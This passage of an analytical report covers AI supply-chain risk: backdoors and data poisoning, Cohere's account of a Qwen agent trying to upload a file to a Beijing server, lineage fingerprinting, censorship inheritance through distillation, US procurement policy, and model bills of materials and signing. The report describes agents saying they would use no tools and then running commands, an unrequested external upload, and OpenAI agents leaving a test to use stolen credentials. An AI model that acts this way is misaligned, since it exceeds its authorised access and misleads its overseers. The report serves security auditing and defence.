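A buyer can also try to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues show that adding random noise to a classifier's inputs can work, but only if the buyer knows roughly how large the attacker's changes to the inputs will be. Extra training is less dependable because some of the researchers' backdoors survive it.

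*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who can only poison data is less able to keep a backdoor's trigger rule secret. Suppose the attacker tries to plant a secret rule for recognising triggers by giving the training program examples labelled "trigger" or "not a trigger". If the program learns the rule well enough for the backdoor to work, anyone with a similar set of labelled examples can run the same program and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't plant it this way. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked for the attacker and resisted reconstruction.

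The defender needs labelled examples of the trigger to do this, and an auditor scanning a model for the first time has none. Kaneko's result is therefore more useful after an attack, when investigators have logs of the inputs that set off the behaviour and want to block similar ones. It also doesn't cover some forms of poisoning, such as training inputs that the attacker has constructed around a secret key.

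The two results suggest that a government's access to the developer matters a lot. A government that can only publish web pages for crawlers to collect has to rely on poisoning, which is more likely to leave a rule that investigators can reconstruct. A government that can compel the developer may be able to control training or alter the weights directly, and Kaneko's proof offers no protection against that.

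## Telling a planted backdoor from a training accident

Suspicious behaviour can be found without a scanner. In October 2026, an open-weight model from Alibaba tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during a test in Canada. The published evidence fits a training accident better than a planted backdoor, but it isn't conclusive.

### What Cohere saw

The Canadian AI company Cohere was testing Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which Alibaba had released in August. Users had already downloaded the model more than three million times, according to Cornelißen (2026), in *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*. It was working as an agent that could run commands on a computer, which Cohere kept in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no route to the internet. Its task was a defensive one from a Microsoft benchmark, to write a rule for detecting when someone uses curl, a common file-transfer program, to download a malicious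 script and then runs it.

Cohere reported in *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model*, published on October 26, that the model wrote in its reasoning that it would use no tools, and then used several. According to Constantin (2026), in *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing*, the model listed the files in a temporary folder, checked which transfer programs the machine had and read its network settings. It then tried to upload a test string to a bucket, a named container for files, on Alibaba Cloud in Beijing, but the sandbox blocked the connection. Franzen (2026), in *Cohere's test caught an open source Qwen3.8 model trying to 'phone home'*, notes that the attempted upload contained only the test string, not the folder listing or the network settings.

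Cohere saw this behaviour in fewer than one call in 100,000. When it ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct detection rule. Cohere calculated that a service handling 10 million agent steps a week could still have up to 100 such calls a week. That projection rests on very few events. If Cohere saw one unprompted upload in 100,000 calls, the 95% range for the true rate would be about one in 4 million to one in 18,000. For the same service, that would be between 3 and 560 calls a week.

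### Replaying the command

Cohere then looked for the cause by prefilling, or giving the model the beginning of a command and letting it write the rest. It repeated this hundreds of times at each step. Constantin reports that in 23% to 36% of completions, the model directed the command to an internal address from which cloud servers fetch temporary access keys. Cohere interpreted this as an attempt to take credentials. But servers on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds all use that address, so this behavior isn't evidence of a link to China.

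Another result is less alarming than it looks. When Cohere added an option that saves a download to disk, the share of completions containing a web address rose from 4% to 92%, and the share naming a host on Cohere's watchlist rose from 0.5% to 23%. A download command needs an address, so the option probably caused most of both increases. Among completions with an address, the watchlist share rose from about 13% (0.5 ÷ 4) to 25% (23 ÷ 92), assuming that Cohere measured both figures against all completions. Even that doubling is uncertain, because with a few hundred completions, 0.5% is only one or two cases.

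Critics told TechCrunch that prefilling had steered the model towards the behaviour, according to Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026). Cohere answered that the original upload attempt happened without prefilling. Both points are fair. The prefilled tests are evidence of what the model writes once it has begun a network command, but don't measure how often it begins one.

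Cohere released the transcript, the exact tokens and a script so that others could check its work. On October 29 the security company Check Point published its own replays in *Backdoor or Confused Agent?* (2026). The company had the model complete the recorded command 64 times, starting after the test string and just before the destination. Wes (2026), in *The Upload Attempt Was Real. The Backdoor Was Still a Hypothesis*, reports that the replays produced 52 different hosts, including invalid addresses and some that appeared to be on the local machine or network.

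If each replay produced one host, no host can have appeared in more than 13 replays (20%). A backdoor built to contact one particular server should have produced that server's name in nearly every replay. The trigger should also have been present, because a language model responds only to its input text, and an exact replay would include all of that text. The variety of hosts is therefore fairly strong evidence against a backdoor with a fixed destination, but weaker evidence against a cruder one that encourages uploads to any server.

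Cornelißen notes that one set of 64 addresses the model generated included Amazon and Microsoft hosts as well as placeholders, but that an Alibaba Cloud host was the most common destination in Cohere's tests.

Check Point also tried starting the replay earlier. The model's command had checked whether curl and a similar program, wget, were available. Swapping the order of the two names changed how often the model went on to write a network command with curl. A habit of completing familiar text would be sensitive to such details, but a badly made trigger might be too.

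Check Point acknowledges that both of its experiments begin after the model has started to use a tool, so they can't measure how often a fresh task would lead to an upload. Wes concludes that the evidence supports "an unsafe action attempt, not a proven backdoor", and recommends withholding broad authority from the model while people investigate.

### Four explanations

Cohere offered two explanations, a leftover from training and a deliberate mechanism for contacting home. Check Point's title adds a confused agent. Several critics suggested that the model was simply testing the rule it had to write. These explanations predict different things:

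| Explanation | Destination | Payload | Trigger | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted backdoor | A working address that the planter controls | Useful data, or a signal that reveals the machine | A particular phrase or circumstance | High whenever the trigger appears |
| Leftover from training | Addresses like those used in training, some of them dead | Test files and placeholders | Tasks or commands that resemble training | Rare in ordinary use, common after a familiar command |
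| Confused agent | Anything plausible, including local and invalid addresses | Whatever suits the imagined task | None, though muddled text makes it likelier | Low, with different actions each time |
| Test of the detection rule | A local or harmless address | Harmless text | Tasks about detecting file transfers | Recurs on similar tasks |

The destination is the strongest evidence against a planted backdoor. Franzen sent a request to the bucket named in the command and received an error saying it did not exist. A missing bucket can't collect data, but this isn't conclusive because someone may have deleted it after Cohere's test. The payload also fits poorly, since the model had just read information about the machine and sent none of it. A spy might want only a signal, because any request reveals the sender's internet address, but most of the hosts in the replays can't have belonged to one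 spy.

The clean re-run shows that the prompt alone did not reliably set off the upload. The trigger could still have been in something the model wrote or read during the first run, but a trigger that appears by luck would be of little use to whoever planted it. A rare behaviour could still be deliberate, because testers are less likely to catch it.

Training could be a more ordinary explanation for the Beijing address. Сизов (2026) explains in *ШІ модель Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади*, a Ukrainian account of the TechCrunch report, that companies train agents in thousands of practice environments and reward them for completing tasks. If Alibaba's environments routinely saved files to Alibaba's cloud, a model could learn to save files there by default. Cohere itself suggests that logs from such environments may have entered the training data without proper cleaning.

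Two earlier reports fit this account. Constantin writes that in August a developer described a Qwen3.8 model producing unrequested signed links to Alibaba Cloud storage, and that in September an agent project logged eleven fetches from addresses on one Alibaba host. Signed links give temporary permission to open a file, so a practice environment with cloud storage would generate them in bulk. These reports also make it less likely that the whole episode came from Cohere's set-up.

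There is some direct evidence of confusion. According to Cornelißen, The Register found that the model's reasoning referred to an earlier conversation that never took place. Agents can lose track like this during a long session, as old commands and results pile up in their context, but an invented history could mislead a model after only a few steps. Confusion would explain the broken promise to use no tools and the invalid addresses in the replays, but not why Alibaba's hosts came up so often. Confusion may have led the model to issue the command, while habits from training supplied the address.

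Some people with relevant experience support the idea that the model was testing its rule. One developer who writes detection rules for a living called the incident "a nothingburger" and argued that trying a harmless version of an attack is a normal way to establish a baseline. Kostas, who works in cybersecurity, thought the model might have done it to inspect the resulting logs: "Unnecessary and potentially unsafe? Absolutely. Malicious? Not necessarily." Franzen seems right in replying that an upload to an outside bucket would have been a poor test, because the rule was supposed to detect a download followed by execution.

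Cohere's log showed the upload command in full, so the model hid very little by writing beforehand that it would use no tools. The word "secretly" in the headline of AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) nevertheless suggests deception. According to Bot Mutiny, one sceptic who read the released transcripts was largely convinced that Qwen makes up suspicious web addresses, but saw no sign of a backdoor planted by Alibaba or of deliberate concealment by the model. Adam Karvonen, a researcher at Truthful AI, also guessed that the upload was a training artefact. These are informed opinions about one transcript, which stops before the result of the upload command.

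Alibaba could say much more, but it had not answered requests from VentureBeat and The Register by October 27, and AsiaOne reported that it was not immediately available outside business hours. Silence over a couple of days is not evidence of guilt, and a denial would be likely whether or not the company was guilty.

### Why opportunity is not enough

Alibaba is a Chinese company, and Chinese law can require it to assist the intelligence services. These facts matter to an auditor, but they bear on how likely tampering was before the incident, and the incident itself has to supply the rest. In Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, the two parts are separate:

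odds of planting after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if planted) ÷ P(evidence if accidental).

A law that lets a government compel a developer raises the prior odds that a backdoor was planted. The Beijing address then adds little evidence, because Alibaba presumably trains its models on its own cloud whether or not an official has ever given it an order. To use invented numbers, suppose an auditor started with a 1% chance that the backdoor was planted. If the address were equally likely either way, the chance would stay at 1%. If the 52 hosts were ten times more likely after an accident than with a planted backdoor, it would fall to about 0.1%. An auditor who started out much more suspicious would also end up more suspicious, which may be why people who agree about the transcript still disagree about Alibaba.

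The law also applies to every Chinese developer, including those whose models have never tried to upload anything, so it can't explain why this model did. Many developers compared the case to an American model that tried to send data to Amazon's cloud. Eugene Cheah, an AI developer, asked whether a future Cohere model that pointed back to Cohere's own training environment would deserve the same suspicion. The comparison is a good answer to the charge of espionage, but it doesn't excuse the behaviour, since an unrequested upload to Amazon would also be a security problem.

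Proof that a backdoor was planted would not identify who planted it. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets or poisoned copies of a model can lead coding agents to carry out malicious actions. A supplier, a criminal or a rogue employee could therefore be responsible. Another government could also have planted the backdoor and used an address in Beijing to make Alibaba take the blame.

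### Evidence that would bear on intent

Consistency is the easiest evidence for outsiders to collect. A planted behaviour should appear under the same condition and serve the same end across many runs, and perhaps across several versions of the model. If Check Point's replays had produced the address of one live bucket 60 times out of 64, the case for planting would be far stronger. Investigators would still have to find out who controlled the bucket, because a model can memorise an address that occurs often in its training data.

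Benefit to the state is weaker evidence of a planted backdoor than it seems. Cohere's test string would have been worthless to Beijing, which counts against espionage. But a useful result can also be accidental. Insecure code for American agencies would help China's hackers whatever produced it, and Booz Allen measured such a gap but had no proof of intent. Benefit means more when it is specific and hard to arrange, for example if a model sent out only the credentials of defence contractors.

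If Alibaba's training logs contained practice tasks that uploaded test strings to this bucket, they would explain nearly all of the behaviour and could come close to clearing the company. Outsiders could search public code and web archives for the bucket's name, and could test any earlier versions of the model that Alibaba has published to see at which stage of training the behaviour appeared. Cohere is therefore a little too strong in saying that nobody outside the lab that trained the model can tell whether the behaviour is a training artefact or intended. But failing to find a source in public data would prove nothing, because the practice environments are private.

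Documents and testimony from insiders remain the most direct evidence of government involvement. In the Qwen case, the bucket's account records would be especially useful because they would show who opened it and when. Alibaba holds those records and would have to produce them in a form that others could check. No such evidence has come out, either for or against government involvement.

Auditors also need to know whether models from other countries do the same. Cohere published no equivalent results for its own models, American models such as Meta's Llama, or other Chinese models such as DeepSeek. Ivan Zhang, Cohere's co-founder, told TechCrunch that Cohere's models pick up strange habits in training, and that "it's really hard to assign intention or motivation". American models have gone much further than Qwen's blocked upload. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) describes OpenAI models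 that left a test and used stolen credentials to get into part of the production systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The head of Hugging Face said this all happened autonomously, so agents evidently take unauthorised actions on networks without a government behind them.

Comparing models at Qwen's natural upload rate would take many calls. If Qwen attempts an upload once in 100,000 calls and a rival never does, an auditor would need about 600,000 calls to each model to expect six attempts from Qwen and none from the rival. If the two models were alike, a split that lopsided would occur with probability 2 × (½)⁶, or about 3%. Prefilling would take far fewer calls. The auditor could give several models the same unfinished command and count how often each completes it with its own developer's cloud. If American models named Amazon, Google or Microsoft hosts as readily as Qwen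 named Alibaba's, the Beijing address would lose most of its value as evidence of a planted backdoor.

### Who gains from each account

Cohere sells models to governments and competes with Alibaba for business customers. In its post, it promotes its own "sovereign" models, asks governments to clarify whether their restrictions on Chinese AI cover models running on their own computers, and credits the test to a new security business. The post appeared within a week of an American order removing DeepSeek's products from federal civilian agencies. These are reasons to be careful with Cohere's choice of what to test and publish, especially the missing comparisons. But Cohere also reported the low rate and the clean re-run, which both weaken its case, and named training as a possible cause.

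Check Point sells firewalls and security products for AI agents. It gains if customers believe that any agent may misbehave on a network, so a Chinese backdoor and a confused agent would help its business equally. Alibaba has an obvious interest in the innocent explanation. The released tokens reduce the need to trust any of these companies, because anyone with enough hardware can repeat the replays. Accepting the account of the original upload still requires trusting Cohere, because the only record is its own log.

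Companies can protect themselves before they know whether a behavior was planted or accidental. Cohere advises them to block agents' internet access by default, and Wes suggests checking what network access each agent actually has. For example, a refund agent needs access to the firm's accounts and payment system, but has no reason to contact an outside storage bucket in any country.

Blocking the network would not fix slow refunds. To investigate their cause, the firm could fine-tune a model from another country on the same tickets and see whether the same customers wait longer. If they do, the tickets are the likelier cause. The comparison would be much weaker evidence if the second model turned out to be a relabelled or distilled copy of the first.

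## Tracing which earlier models a model was built from

Before relying on a second model for comparison, the refund firm should check which earlier models both were built from. Auditors can often confirm that two models share weights. Distillation, in which one model is trained on another's outputs, is harder to establish. Neither relationship proves that a model inherited an earlier model's behaviour.

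### Where country labels fail

Nvidia, an American company, publishes a model called AceReason-Nemotron-7B. Chang, Shah and colleagues (2026) explain in *Models don't have passports* that Nvidia made it by further training DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. DeepSeek had made that model by training an Alibaba model on the outputs of its own model, R1. The label "American" correctly describes who released AceReason, but its weights came from Alibaba by way of DeepSeek. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, has also built on American weights, distilling R1 into two models that started from Meta's Llama.

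Fine-tuning keeps most of what the original weights contain. Merging mixes the weights of several models, so a merged model can have parents in two countries. Renaming a model changes only its label. Distillation copies no weights but can still pass on behaviour. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission, Luong (2026) puts the number of Qwen derivatives on Hugging Face at more than 100,000. Tracing derivatives is harder because companies rarely record how they alter the models they download, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026).

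Chang and colleagues list six facts that a phrase like "Chinese model" conflates: who released the model, whose weights it started from, where its data came from, which other models helped to train it, who operates it, and how it behaves. Lineage covers whose weights the model started from and, in part, which other models helped to train it. The boundary is disputable, because their definition counts formal distillation as descent but not ordinary training on text that another model wrote, and the two can look much the same from outside.

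### What developers declare

The easiest evidence of lineage to obtain is the developer's own description. A model card, the page that accompanies a published model, often names the base model, and the configuration file gives the number and size of the layers. Reading these requires no special access. But a developer can leave out the base model, and someone who renames and republishes a model can drop the original description, so these records are reliable only if everyone who built or republished the model was honest and careful.

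It took an independent developer to trace Cursor's Composer 2 to Moonshot. According to Albergotti, Anysphere, which owns Cursor, used Moonshot's Kimi 2.5 as the base, and critics attacked the choice in March 2026. A customer relying on Cursor's name alone would have taken Composer 2 for an American model. The discovery provided no evidence about whether Composer 2 kept Kimi's political tendencies.

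Asking a model who made it is a poor substitute for a declaration. *Model self identification could be subliminally transferred*, a post on LessWrong, describes fine-tuning one base model on answers from different sources. After training on human-written answers, the model identified itself as GPT in 45.5% of samples and as Claude in 2.8%. Training on GPT-4o's answers instead raised the GPT figure to 70.5%, and training on answers from Claude models raised the Claude figure to more than 50%. Answers from DeepSeek-V3 had little effect. A model can therefore name a company whose weights it doesn't contain, or fail to name one whose outputs it was trained on.

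### Comparing weights and tokenizers

An auditor who has both models' files can compare the weights directly. Models trained separately start from different random numbers, so their weights end up largely unrelated even if they share a design. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, so the new model resembles its base model too closely for chance to explain. A shared tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens, is a weaker clue. Developers usually keep the base model's vocabulary, but unrelated models can also use the same tokenizer.

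In April 2026, the American networking company Cisco released the Model Provenance Kit, a free program for tracing model lineage. It examines the architecture, the tokenizer and five signals computed from the weights. According to SecurityWeek, it can compare two given models or search Cisco's database for a model's closest relative. The database began with about 150 base models, according to Particle.news' *Cisco Launches Open-Source Toolkit to Verify AI Model Lineage*. In a test on 111 pairs of models, the kit was right 96.4% of the time. It missed four related pairs, all involving extreme distillation or major structural edits.

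Four errors in 111 come to 3.6%, so those misses must have been the only errors. The reported F1 score of 0.963 reveals how many pairs were related:

F1 = 2 × correct matches ÷ (2 × correct matches + false matches + missed matches).

The kit missed four matches, so it must have found 52 of the 56 related pairs (93%). It made no false matches among the 55 unrelated pairs. This is a good result for comparing two models, but 55 pairs are too few to show that a database search would be as reliable, because the true false-match rate could still be as high as about 5%. Even a 1% rate would produce one or two false matches, on average, each time an auditor checked a model against 150 unrelated ones.

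In principle, comparing weights cannot show that one model was distilled from another, because the student model never receives the teacher's weights. Heavily restructuring a model can also hide its relationship to an earlier one. An outsider who can use Composer 2 only through Cursor has no weights to compare.

### Behavioural fingerprints

A behavioural fingerprint summarises how a model responds to fixed inputs, so it might detect a relationship that passed through outputs alone. The company VAIL gives each model the same tokens and records its logits, the raw scores that the model assigns to every possible next token. From these, VAIL estimates a matrix A, a table of numbers that approximates how the model turns inputs into scores. It then calculates the matrix's eigenvalues. A number λ is an eigenvalue if there is some non-zero list of numbers v that the matrix only rescales:

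A v = λ v.

The sizes of the eigenvalues form the fingerprint, and comparing two fingerprints gives a similarity score between 0 and 1.

This method requires the model's logits but not its weights, so it doesn't work on a service that returns only text. Enough further training would make it miss a relationship, because the training changes the behaviour that the fingerprint records. Shared training data can produce false matches by making unrelated models look alike. Some developers may also try to hide a relationship. Jamestown's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* reports that some published research aims to conceal a student model's origin, so the lack of a match doesn't prove that a model is independent.

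### Cisco's study of Nvidia's models

Cisco and VAIL tested both kinds of fingerprint in August 2026 on Nvidia's Nemotron family. The family is a good test because Nvidia documents which models started from Qwen weights, which from Llama weights and which from Nvidia's own. For each Nemotron model, Chang and colleagues ranked the other models in a catalogue by their similarity to it and counted the Qwen models among the nearest. Cisco's method used the 15 nearest in a catalogue of 184 models, and VAIL's used the 100 nearest in a catalogue of 1,159.

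| Starting weights | Qwen share of nearest models, Cisco | Qwen share of nearest models, VAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| Nvidia's own | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Qwen's share of the whole catalogue | 12.0% | 14.9% |

In Cisco's data, Qwen models were 1.74 times as common near the Qwen-based Nemotrons as in the whole catalogue, and in VAIL's data they were 1.89 times as common. Both methods put the three groups in the order expected from Nvidia's documents. To test whether chance could explain this, the researchers shuffled the group labels 100,000 times. Judging by the reported p-values, no shuffle matched the real pattern in Cisco's data and only one did in VAIL's. This test somewhat overstates the certainty, because several of the models are variants from the same series. Qwen's popularity doesn't explain the result, because Google's and Meta's models showed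 no similar excess of Qwen neighbours.

The averages are less useful for judging a single model. In Cisco's data, both the Qwen-based models and the models that started from Nvidia's own weights had between one and five Qwen models among their 15 nearest. An auditor who found four Qwen models near an unknown model could not tell which group it belonged to. The study shows that traces of ancestry survive retraining and a change of publisher, but comparing a model directly with a likely parent is a better test in an individual case.

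VAIL also found more Qwen neighbours than expected around the models with Nvidia's own weights, while Cisco did not. Nvidia has used Qwen models to generate training data, which could affect behaviour without leaving a trace in the weights. Chang and colleagues consider this a possible explanation for the different results, but they can't rule out that differences between the two catalogues are responsible.

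### Whether a student inherits its teacher's censorship

In CTGT's experiment of July 2026, a finance model did not reproduce the censorship of its teacher, DeepSeek V4 Flash, which is evidence that influence can disappear between teacher and student. The students started from GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight models. *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*, a Hacker News thread where CTGT's founder, Cyril Gorlla, posted as cgorlla, describes the scoring. One of the 152 prompt pairs matched the Great Leap Forward with the Holodomor, the famine in Soviet Ukraine. AI judges scored the answers from 0 to 100, and their scores correlated closely with human scores on a sample of 96 (0.948).

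The measure was the gap between the scores for the Chinese subject and its counterpart, which cancels out a general reluctance to discuss atrocities. On the core political pairs, the teacher's gap was 45.45 points. Every student's gap stayed within one point of that of the model it started from.

Several readers replied that this was self-evident, because the training data dealt only with finance and contained nothing sensitive about China. Gorlla answered that companies usually distil for narrow tasks like this one, and that the question was whether unrelated data could carry the censorship. The question was reasonable, because in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a teacher that favoured owls passed the preference to a student through number sequences alone. However, *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) found this hidden transfer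 to be much weaker between different models than within the same one. DeepSeek and GPT-OSS have different starting weights, so there was little reason to expect it in the case CTGT chose. The training was also small. One critic quoted CTGT's write-up as listing fewer than 200 retained examples.

CTGT tested only one pairing, but an earlier result is consistent with its finding. *R1dacted* (2025) examined the six smaller models that DeepSeek itself had distilled from R1 onto Qwen and Llama, and found very few censored answers, most of them about Tiananmen Square.

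*Open distillation of hereditary traits* (Conmy, 2026) reports a contrary result. Conmy trained a small Llama base model on answers that Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B gave to 20,000 general prompts. A classifier found only four examples about sensitive Chinese topics, and Conmy removed them. The trained Llama model still denied about 35% of documented facts on such topics, compared with about 1% without this training and about 44% for Qwen. Adding 660 prompts about China with answers from a more honest model lowered the rate to about 5%. Follow-up work suggests that more general political content in the data may have transmitted the behavior, so the classifier may have been screening for the wrong content.

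The two experiments may disagree because GPT-OSS had already learned how to answer questions before it was trained on a few finance problems, whereas Conmy's Llama had not and learned its whole manner of answering from Qwen. If that is the reason, a company that distils a Chinese model into a raw base model to make a general assistant has more reason to worry than one that adds a narrow skill to a finished chatbot. Nobody has yet tested this by changing one factor at a time.

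Hidden conditional behaviour may be inherited differently from habits that show up in ordinary answers. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) found that student models inherited little of a planted backdoor when trained on a teacher model's text, but could inherit substantially more when trained on the teacher's probabilities for each next token. It concludes that distillation is not a reliable barrier to backdoors.

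Even direct descent doesn't determine how a model behaves. The American company Perplexity retrained DeepSeek-R1 on about 40,000 prompts covering some 300 censored topics and released the result as R1-1776. *R1dacted* tested the new model on 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored and found none of the same censorship. A weight comparison should correctly identify R1-1776 as a DeepSeek descendant, but it would be a mistake to infer from the match that the model censors these topics.

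### The US order on DeepSeek

Since October 2026, US federal procurement rules have depended partly on which earlier models a product was built from. Under a 2018 law on supply chain security, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove them from their systems. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), the order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". It is dated July 24 but appeared in the Federal Register only on October 20. It exempts national security systems, does not apply to private computers, and lets agencies request exceptions.

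The phrase "developed using" does not limit how distant the connection can be. Read literally, it could cover R1-1776, AceReason-Nemotron-7B and CTGT's finance student models, which range from a retrained copy to models with no DeepSeek weights. In *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, Udinmwen (2026) calls third-party implementations a major tracking challenge. If vendors handed over their files, comparing weights could help an agency find retrained copies. It would probably miss CTGT's student models, because their weights come from OpenAI.

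The order is also broader than its stated reason. EconoTimes' *DHS Orders DeepSeek Removal From Federal Civilian Agency Systems* (2026) reports that the government cited a risk to sensitive information. That risk is a strong argument against sending government documents to DeepSeek's own service, but a much weaker one against running a derivative model on an agency's own servers, where DeepSeek can't normally reach the data. The government may have other reasons, since the notice refers to evidence the government reviewed.

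China objected on the day of publication and defended DeepSeek, according to the Associated Press's *China Defends DeepSeek After US Ban of Its AI From Government Systems* (2026). Beijing has an interest in the company's exports, so its objection is weak evidence about the order's merits.

### The House report and the case against blanket bans

The November report by the House Homeland Security Committee and a second House committee proposes extending controls well beyond DeepSeek. It first finds that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but that "much of that use is hard to track". The committees investigated for seven months, with documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere. They compare the models to equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, since Congress eventually funded a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment, and argue that a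 model is harder to trace than a radio on a tower. The comparison is a reason to act early, but only if the models turn out to be dangerous enough to remove.

*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) summarises the 12 recommendations. They include an American open-weight initiative, a standard for where models come from, systematic evaluation of Chinese models, and an AI bill of materials, a component list that would record the base model. The committees also want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, supports the report's warning and expects companies to ignore security as long as the Chinese models are cheaper.

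Opponents argue that a ban by origin targets the wrong property. Jane Horvath, a lawyer and former chief privacy officer at Apple, told Albergotti that CTGT's research calls a ban into question: "These are raw materials. It's software." Her argument relies heavily on one experiment about political answers, which can't rule out insecure code or a hidden trigger. Chang and colleagues, more cautiously, take no position on which restrictions to adopt, but point out that a country label can cover a locally hosted model whose foreign publisher has no continuing access to it. Cisco adds that the same label can miss a model from a permitted country that descends directly from restricted weights. Cisco sells AI security products, so it has a commercial interest in lineage checks, but AceReason-Nemotron-7B is a real example of how a label can hide a foreign ancestor.

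A precautionary ban is easiest to defend for systems where a hidden backdoor would do serious damage, since no scan can rule one out. For other uses, the evidence required should depend on the risk. If a government fears that a foreign company will collect data or switch a service off, it needs to know who hosts and updates the model. If it fears inherited behaviour, it needs to trace the model's lineage and then test the model itself. A rule about lineage depends on vendors knowing their own models' ancestry. A vendor could tell an agency in good faith that it had never used DeepSeek and still be selling a DeepSeek derivative, because the company that supplied its base model had not disclosed its origin.

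## Bills of materials and digital signatures for models and datasets

A vendor may not know which models and datasets its own model was built from, so governments want every company in the supply chain to pass this information on in a standard form, called a bill of materials. Digital signatures let a buyer check who issued the bill of materials and who released the model, but neither the bill nor the signatures can show whether the information is true.

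### What the list contains

Software companies already keep such lists, because most programs contain a lot of code that other people wrote. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), published in July with agencies from more than a dozen other countries, specifies that a list should give each component's name, version, producer, licence and hash, and the other components it depends on. When someone finds a flaw in a widely used component, a company can search its lists to learn which of its products are affected.

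The guidance also asks authors to mark missing information as either unknown or withheld. An auditor of AI models could then tell whether a vendor doesn't know its base model and needs to ask its supplier, or has chosen to withhold the name, which a buyer can question.

CISA's document adds no fields for AI. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published those in May, as minimum elements for an AI bill of materials. They fall into seven groups, covering the bill itself, the whole system, and the system's models, datasets, infrastructure, security measures and performance. A model's entry should include a hash of the weights, the training techniques, the licence and the companies that produced the model. A dataset's entry should describe where the data came from and the methods used to collect, filter and label it and to generate any synthetic data. An accurate entry could therefore show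 that a foreign supplier wrote the fine-tuning examples. The infrastructure entry can list firmware and link to a separate bill of materials for the hardware.

The guidance has no separate element for lineage, which goes in the model's description with capabilities and limitations. It mentions the earlier models used for fine-tuning or distillation only as examples of what to write there. Under a general rule on dependencies, authors are also asked to record when one component is "largely derived" from another. This should cover a fine-tuned copy of DeepSeek's weights, but it is less clear that it covers CTGT's finance models, which contain none of those weights. A buyer who cares about distillation should ask about it explicitly.

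The G7 elements are voluntary, and the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group acknowledges that a list isn't sufficient to secure a supply chain. The list also contains little about model behaviour. It can record known limitations and security test results, but no element covers whether a model treats customers from different countries differently.

### SPDX and CycloneDX

Companies need a common file format so that programs can read each other's lists. The two main ones are SPDX, which began as a way to record software licences, and CycloneDX, which came from the security community. Both now have fields for AI:

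| What an auditor wants to know | SPDX | CycloneDX |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | A "descendant of" link between two models | A list of ancestors in the model's pedigree |
| Training data | A "trained on" link to a dataset | Datasets named in the model card, or listed as components of type "data" |
| Training method | Free text about training, plus hyperparameters (the settings of the training run) | The learning approach, task and architecture |
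| Known problems | Limitations and a safety risk rating | Technical limitations, ethical considerations and fairness assessments |
| Origin of a dataset | The collection process, preprocessing and known bias | The dataset's owners, stewards and custodians |

SPDX has more detailed fields than CycloneDX for recording how a dataset was produced, and that information matters more to an audit of state influence than the name of the dataset's owner. CycloneDX keeps most of the information about a model in an embedded model card. Whether anyone fills in the fields matters more than which format they choose. Germany's cybersecurity agency accepts either format in its technical guideline for manufacturers, as long as the file uses at least CycloneDX 1.6 or SPDX 3.0.1 (BSI, 2025).

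### How model signing works

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, published a common format for signing models in 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe how it works:

1. The developer's program computes a hash of every file in the release, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer.
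2. It writes the hashes into a single list, called a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with the developer's private key and saves the signature in a separate file, which leaves the model itself unchanged.
4. After downloading the model, the user's program checks the signature with the matching public key, hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest.

The model passes only if the signature on the manifest is valid and, for every file i,

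H(downloaded file i) = hash of file i in the manifest,

where H is the hash formula. Signing one manifest is safer than signing each file separately, because nobody can then combine the weights from one release with the configuration from another.

The user must also specify whose signature to expect. Anyone can create a key and sign a file with it, so a program that accepted any valid signature would accept an altered model signed by the person who altered it.

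*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing a model when training ends and again at publication, because an insider could tamper with the files in between. It also recommends that users verify the model both after downloading it and immediately before loading it.

#### Keys, identities and a public log

A developer who signs with a permanent key has to protect it for years, and anyone who steals it can sign in the developer's name. Sigstore, a free signing service, avoids permanent keys. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the developer or the training system logs in with an existing account and receives a certificate tied to that identity. The certificate lasts just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore then records the signature and certificate in a public log, which lets people verify the model after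 the certificate has expired.

The log could also help reveal state influence. Suppose a government orders a developer to send a modified model to one foreign customer. If the customer accepts only models with an entry in the public log, the developer must either record an extra signature there or send a model that fails the check. Sigstore presents the log as a defence against a rogue insider who secretly signs models in the company's name, and the same defence should work here. But someone has to monitor the log and ask about the extra entry, which could be an ordinary update. The OpenSSF format also allows private Sigstore servers and ordinary keys, which provide no public log.

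### A file that fails and a model that passes

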